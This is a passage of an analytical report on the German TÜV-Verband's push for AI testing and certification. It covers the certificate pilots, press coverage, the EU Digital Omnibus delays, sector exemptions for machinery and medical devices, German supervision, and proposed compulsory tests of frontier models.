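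Three partners took part in the pilot phase: the software company Phnx Alpha, the police of Baden-Württemberg, and CoPilot Pflege ("Pflege" means nursing care). The police are an interesting choice because law enforcement is one of the AI Act's high-risk areas. The association says that the pilots were successful, and the TÜV organisations intend to use the experience in the final test criteria. Hesse gives no results, such as faults that the testers found or changes that a partner had to make. Such results would be better evidence of the programme's value than the fact that the pilots ended.

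The November release gives 2027 as the start of regular operation, slightly later than the association had planned in September. The programme is voluntary, and no provider needs the certificate to sell an AI system under the AI Act.

TÜV Saarland had already made a similar offer in October 2025. Its flyer, *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025), advertises a seal for tested AI applications and promises companies that the TÜV name will strengthen their customers' trust. The TÜV-Verband made the same argument about trust in 2022, and TÜV Saarland is now making it to paying clients. Voluntary certificates also let the TÜV companies earn money from AI testing without the stricter law that Bühler wanted. If the certificates sell well, they could weaken the case for mandatory testing by showing that the market provides tests where buyers want them. But a rejected job applicant doesn't choose the employer's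 software, and the employer may see little reason to pay more for a certified product.

### How the press reported it

Of 17 news items examined, eight were about the November 2026 survey, six about the certificate and three about earlier surveys. The examination covered the full text of four items and only the headlines and opening lines of the other 13.

None of the eight headlines on the 2026 survey mentions independent testing. Three items share a headline saying that four out of five people use AI and that companies are catching up: *Vier von fünf nutzen KI* (2026) on the portal freenet, *Vier von fünf nutzen KI* (2026) in the Rhein-Zeitung, and *Vier von fünf nutzen KI* (2026) from the financial news service dpa-AFX. *TÜV-Umfrage*, a dpa text on the website news.de, also leads with the rapid growth in use. In the newspaper taz, the headline above Lagozinski's *Unser neuer Alltag mit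 KI* (2026) plays on the Lord's Prayer: "give us this day our daily AI".

The headlines of *Vier von fünf Deutschen nutzen KI-Chatbots*, on a business news site, and of the article by Neiss both combined growing use with growing worries. The headline on the engineering site ingenieur.de, *Gesundheitsdaten, Finanzen, Passwörter* (Ilina, 2026), focused on private data instead. It mentions passwords, although only 2% (about five) of the 248 people who had shared personal or confidential information with an AI had shared passwords or login details.

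The survey did not put compulsory testing in the headlines, if that was the association's aim. Neiss reports the 94% only near the end, and the first quotation from Bühler is about how easy AI has become to use.

The September announcement of the certificate fared better in the press. The TÜV-Verband published its release at 9 a.m. Within two hours, Rhein-Zeitung's *Soll Vertrauen stärken* (2026) and Tageblatt's *Soll Vertrauen stärken* (2026) were online with identical headlines and opening lines. That afternoon, heise online repeated both in *Soll Vertrauen stärken* (2026), a social media post linking to its article. The headline, that the TÜV is planning an AI certificate to strengthen trust, also appeared in dpa-AFX's *Soll Vertrauen stärken* (2026), with a different opening. The four items therefore represent far fewer than four independent editorial judgements.

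The two regional papers and the heise post open by asking whether it is safe to give an AI sensitive data and whether its answers are right, and then say that a TÜV programme should soon help. This makes the certificate sound like advice for ChatGPT users, but the association's own release describes it as proof that companies can show to customers and business partners. It will help a private user only if the tool's provider has bought a certificate that covers data safety and accuracy.

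Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wie gut KI ist*, a bylined article published three weeks later, was more sceptical. The headline puts a question mark after the TÜV seal. According to the introduction, the article will explain why AI is difficult to certify and whether it will ever get a TÜV sticker.

Of the four items examined in full, only *One year of ChatGPT* mentions an opposing position, Habeck's, which it covers in one sentence while quoting Bühler three times. The website that published the dpa text in English added a closing paragraph that misreported the 63% who considered AI training useful as "over two-thirds". heise online quotes no critic but adds figures from outside the association. Valve World Expo includes neither critics nor outside figures. Hesse adds a caveat about what a certificate can guarantee, but treats the association's survey as proof that people want independent checks.

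None of the four mentions that TÜV companies earn money from testing, though one more clause would have been enough. Hesse's readers can infer this because the article describes a service for companies. Readers of the 2023 dpa report learn only that the TÜV-Verband commissioned the survey and that its managing director wants stricter rules. Many Germans probably know that the TÜV charges for car inspections, but they may not think of it when a TÜV representative comments on AI.

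## Disputes over delay, sector exemptions and frontier models, 2024 to 2026

Germany's coalition government collapsed in November 2024, three months after the AI Act came into force. The Act applies directly in every EU country, but each government had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would supervise it, and Germany needed a law to do so. Bühler, who was presenting that autumn's opinion survey, asked politicians not to leave this law to the next government. According to Börsen-Zeitung's *TÜV calls for swift implementation of the EU AI Act in Germany*, he said delays would be "harmful in terms of competition policy".

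### Bühler's demands of November 2024

Bühler wanted Germany to quickly develop a "leading market for AI testing and certification" so that trustworthy AI from Europe would become a selling point. A lead market is one that adopts a product early and whose standards other countries then follow. The association had made the same selling-point argument in 2022 without offering evidence. The TÜV companies would be among those selling the testing and certification.

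His other demand, for systematic statistics on the harm AI causes, was more useful. Bühler wanted them so that rules could target real risks. They could show which uses of AI do the most damage, and whether systems that providers checked themselves fail more often than those a notified body tested. If they showed no difference, they would weaken his case for outside tests. But harms that victims seldom notice, such as unfair rejections of job applicants, would hardly appear in the figures.

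Bühler wanted clear guidelines for AI in election campaigns, but asked political parties only for voluntary commitments to use it responsibly.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

A year later, the debate in Brussels was about how much of the Act to postpone. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, under which the high-risk duties would begin once the Commission found that standards and other support were available, and by fixed dates at the latest. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that Parliament and the member states dropped the readiness condition and kept only fixed dates. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates.

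| High-risk AI | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems (Annex III), such as recruitment software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay may last longer for some systems than these dates suggest, because the Act largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin. Under the Commission's proposal, selling one unit before then would also exempt later units of the same type and model, according to *AI omnibus*, a paper by the European digital industry's association, DIGITALEUROPE (2026). A company that launched recruitment software in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it to private employers without even a self-assessment until it substantially changed the software.

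The Omnibus also moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, which already listed the laws on cars and aircraft. This *sector exemption* takes a product group out of the Act's direct requirements and leaves it to the sector's own law. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* says the change was made because AI safety components in machines could otherwise have faced duties under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation.

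The association had lobbied on the proposal since February 2026. In its Lobbyregister entry, *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), it states that it did so "im Sinne der Prüfstellen" (in the interests of the testing bodies), though it also asks that simplification not weaken consumer protection. The Commission's proposal offered testing bodies a single application and assessment procedure, which comes close to the association's request for no double notification.

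### The case for more time

The case for delay was strong. In a text the Council of the EU published, the Commission said that member states were late in naming authorities and testing bodies, and that harmonised standards, guidelines and tools were missing. DIGITALEUROPE cited estimates that only a few European standards would be ready by mid-2026 and several not until late 2026 or 2027. It said companies typically need at least another 12 months to build a new standard into their products.

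Missing standards affect outside tests as well as self-assessment. Under Article 43, the provider of a biometric system must use a notified body if there are no standards to follow. If no notified body had been authorised in time, the provider would have needed a certificate that nobody could issue. The testers also had work left to do, as *KI macht Fehler. Wie der TÜV sie daran hindern will* (Jürgens, 2026) still described it in June 2026 as the TÜV AI.Lab's task to establish how to recognise trustworthy AI.

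The other argument was about cost. The KI Bundesverband (2026) cited the Commission's forecast that companies could save up to €5 billion by 2029, and warned that companies could use contracts to push their duties onto smaller suppliers who lacked the means to fulfil them. The forecast does not account for the harm that AI errors cause to the people affected.

Missing standards justify a delay only until the standards exist. The Bavarian business association vbw told its members in *Handlungshilfe zum Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that the staggered dates were meant to give them time until the standards were ready. But because the dates are fixed, the duties will begin even if the standards are late again, unless legislators grant another delay. In BDI's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE and the Federation of German Industries (BDI) wanted the EU to postpone the duties in a separate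 law and then take its time over larger changes. The EU did not do so, and the legal scholar Raposo complained in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that it had delayed the duties but left the overregulation in place.

### Should sector laws take over?

Manufacturers of lifts and medical devices already follow detailed safety laws. DIGITALEUROPE argued that the AI Act added a second set of requirements without a clear way to combine the two. Like Bitkom, it also warned that too few testing bodies were ready to take on duties under the Act. It therefore wanted to move every product group in Section A to Section B.

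Robert Kilian, a board member of the KI Bundesverband, had warned the Bundestag's digital committee of double approvals in May 2024. Kilian also runs CertifAI, a company that tests AI, so not everyone in the testing business wanted more procedures. In *Nationale Spielräume bei der Umsetzung des europäischen Gesetzes über Künstliche Intelligenz* (Kilian, 2024), he pointed out that the EU must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it adapts the vehicle laws listed in Section B. Inspectors would then check a car's AI as part of the approval the car already needs. On this view, an exempt sector would still have AI rules, but they would be in its own laws.

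The TÜV-Verband disagreed, warning at the Hannover Messe industrial trade fair in April 2026 that exemptions could leave a regulatory vacuum lasting years, followed by a patchwork of rules, standards and deadlines. Kloepfel Consulting's *Implement AI Act swiftly* (2026), which summarises the statement, does not name a speaker. The association called for the Act to be implemented in line with the Commission's proposal, which already included the delay, so the association seems to have objected mainly to the exemptions.

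The TÜV-Verband and eight other organisations had made a similar case in March in an open letter, *Keine Fragmentierung der EU KI-Regulierung* (2026). The signatories accepted that simplification made sense but wanted to achieve it through guidelines on how the AI Act and sector laws fit together. The TÜV AI.Lab and DEKRA, a competitor of the TÜV companies, also signed, and both have an interest in testing. The letter is harder to dismiss as lobbying for business because it also had the support of AlgorithmWatch and ALLAI, which do not sell product tests and whose experts had spoken at the 2022 hearing. KAN (2026), a German commission on occupational safety and standards, likewise wanted the Act to keep strict requirements to protect workers.

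### The TÜV AI.Lab's analysis

The most detailed argument against exemptions came from the TÜV AI.Lab, a joint venture that five TÜV companies founded in 2023. *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (TÜV AI.Lab, 2026) found no requirements specific to AI in eleven of the twelve product laws then in Section A.

The exception was the Machinery Regulation, which requires, for example, that self-learning machines stay within set limits and record decisions that affect safety. But these rules cover only autonomous mobile machines and machines whose behaviour keeps developing. They exclude stationary machines whose AI stopped learning before sale, although the TÜV AI.Lab considers systems that have finished learning especially important in practice. This gap is a good objection to the one exemption the EU has since granted.

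The EU deliberately left AI out of its new Toy Safety Regulation, which refers to the AI Act instead. If the EU took toys out of the AI Act, neither law would cover AI in toys.

The TÜV AI.Lab concluded from these findings that exemptions would mean the "complete deregulation" of AI in these sectors. It expected legislators to finish new sector rules in 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, and the rules to apply from the early to mid-2030s. It estimated that the resulting regulatory gap would last five to ten years in the best case. In the worst case, the EU would never write the rules, because Parliament's proposals did not oblige it to.

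The timetable is plausible for new legislation. DIGITALEUROPE, which is on the other side of the dispute, says that EU legislative procedures took an average of 20 months in the last parliamentary term, and that the AI Act took 39. Manufacturers then need time to adapt. The 2025 toy regulation, for example, will not replace the old directive until August 2030.

The figure of five to ten years, however, overstates the gap in protection that an exemption would create. The AI Act's duties for these products will not start until August 2028, so an exemption would remove no protection before then. If sector rules began to apply between 2031 and 2035, the gap would last roughly two to seven years.

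### The test case of medical devices

On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed a reform of the Medical Device Regulation that would also move medical devices to Section B. The TÜV AI.Lab wrote that the Commission did not share Parliament's view that sector laws already regulate AI sufficiently, but the Commission had itself already proposed an exemption for medical devices. Parliament backed the move by a large majority in March 2026, according to Medical Device Network. The Omnibus nevertheless left medical devices in Section A, and the dispute moved to the reform of the Medical Device Regulation.

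If the exemption passed, software that searches X-ray images for tumours would still need a notified body's certificate, and its manufacturer would still have to manage risks and show that the software performs as intended. The TÜV AI.Lab acknowledges that the present law contains such general requirements, so its claim of complete deregulation goes too far. But the AI Act's specific duties on training data, transparency and human oversight would no longer apply unless the EU replaced them. A notified body could still ask which patients' images the manufacturer had used for training, but it would have no specific rule on what counts as suitable data.

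Supporters of the exemption want to avoid duplicate work. ZVEI, the electrical industry's association, said in E-HEALTH-COM (2026) that the exemption would put the whole assessment procedure into one law and prevent contradictions. The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry, DIHK (2026), also complained that the AI Act overlaps with the rules for medical software. Time is also short for the wider reform, because certificates issued under older law expire in late 2027 and 2028. DIHK (2026) warned that devices without new certificates might have to leave the market.

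The Deutsche Sozialversicherung (2026), which speaks for Germany's social insurers, noted that the Commission wanted to change more than three quarters of the regulation's articles, with possibly far-reaching effects on patient safety. On 30 September, as EU health ministers met, the TÜV-Verband warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that medical devices could be removed from the AI Act in the course of this reform.

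Bühler responded on 3 December 2026, when the European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform. In the headline to his statement, the TÜV-Verband said the committee had missed a chance to improve patient safety. In the summary above the statement, it warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent tests could create new risks for patients.

The TÜV companies have more to lose from fewer tests than from the exemption. Notified bodies would still assess medical AI after an exemption, but they would lose repeat business if manufacturers no longer had to renew their certificates. Since 2024, the association has opposed abolishing these renewals (Lobbyregister, *Überarbeitung der Medizinprodukteverordnung MDR 2017/745/EU*, 2024).

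Parliament and the member states must still agree on the reform, so medical devices remain in Section A for now. Legislators are already rewriting the law, so they could add AI requirements to it without waiting for the 2030s. They could also delay the exemption until those requirements apply, which would avoid both double regulation and a gap in the rules.

### Supervision in Germany

The KI-MIG, the German law that Bühler wanted in November 2024, took much longer than he had hoped. The digital ministry's draft is dated 12 September 2025 in the Lobbyregister, after the EU's deadline for naming national authorities. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, cleared the way for the law only in July 2026.

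In *KI-MIG*, the TÜV-Verband welcomed the plan to concentrate market surveillance at the Federal Network Agency, which had banned the doll Cayla, and called for capable supervision to be built up quickly. Testers and AI companies broadly agreed on how supervision should be organised, since Kilian had also advised against a new authority and overlapping responsibilities, though he wanted the financial regulator to supervise AI for credit checks.

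Germany's National Security Council decided to set up an AI security institute. In June 2026 the TÜV-Verband called the decision an important signal for Germany as a location for AI and asked for close ties between research and practice. Such ties could make the institute's work more useful to industry and also bring work to the TÜV companies. These comments came from the association, not from Bühler personally.

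### Testing frontier models before release

In September 2026, the association extended its demand for compulsory tests to language models and frontier models. *TÜV will Pflichtprüfung für KI-Sprachmodelle* (2026), a news report of 17 September, said that the TÜV wanted independent safety tests of language models such as ChatGPT before release, and that involving testers only during development was not enough. Four days later, the TÜV-Verband called for compulsory tests of frontier models. It quoted its president, Stenkamp, who said that recent safety incidents had shown the dangers of new models.

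The TÜV-Verband said that either authorities or publicly commissioned independent testing organisations could carry out the tests. It also wanted more resources for the EU's AI Office and the German security institute, and international agreements that lead to binding safety rules.

The association and the TÜV AI.Lab developed the idea in a white paper, presented in the TÜV-Verband's *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*. They propose evaluating models during development, before release and while in use, according to *Frontier-KI* in the trade magazine manage it. Testers would consider a model's abilities together with its safeguards and conditions of use. For AI in factories, transport or energy supply, testing organisations would contribute their knowledge of those industries. Europe could also assess models from elsewhere without relying on their developers' claims.

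This goes well beyond Bühler's position in 2022, when he wanted outside tests for systems whose use made them high-risk. The new demand depends on a model's capabilities, regardless of how customers use it. That suits general-purpose models, since nobody can list all their uses in advance. The demand also goes beyond current law, which places extra duties on developers of models with systemic risk but does not require them to wait for an outside body's approval.

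The public commission also improves on the earlier proposals, which left the provider to choose and pay the tester. A tester that works for the state has less reason to please the provider, though much would depend on who selects the testers and sets the pass mark.

Stenkamp also runs TÜV NORD, which plans to test large language models and wants to be a pioneer in the field, according to heise online's *TÜV Nord develops test methods for AI and LLMs*. His company could therefore be hired to do such tests. But the demand is not purely commercial, because the association would also accept tests by authorities, which might bring the TÜV companies no work.

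In 2023, the association conceded that comprehensive tools for testing frontier models did not exist. Testers can check for particular dangers, such as whether a model helps users break into computer systems, but passing those checks would not show that the model is safe in general. Legislators would also have to decide which updates require a new test, which Bühler's 2022 proposal did not specify.

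The EU's power over foreign developers is also limited. It could keep an untested model off the European market, but it could hardly force an American or Chinese company to let testers in during development. A developer could also release the model everywhere except Europe, where people would lose its benefits and still face some of its risks, such as cyberattacks from abroad. The demand for binding international rules is therefore essential to the proposal, but Germany and the EU can't bring about such rules alone.
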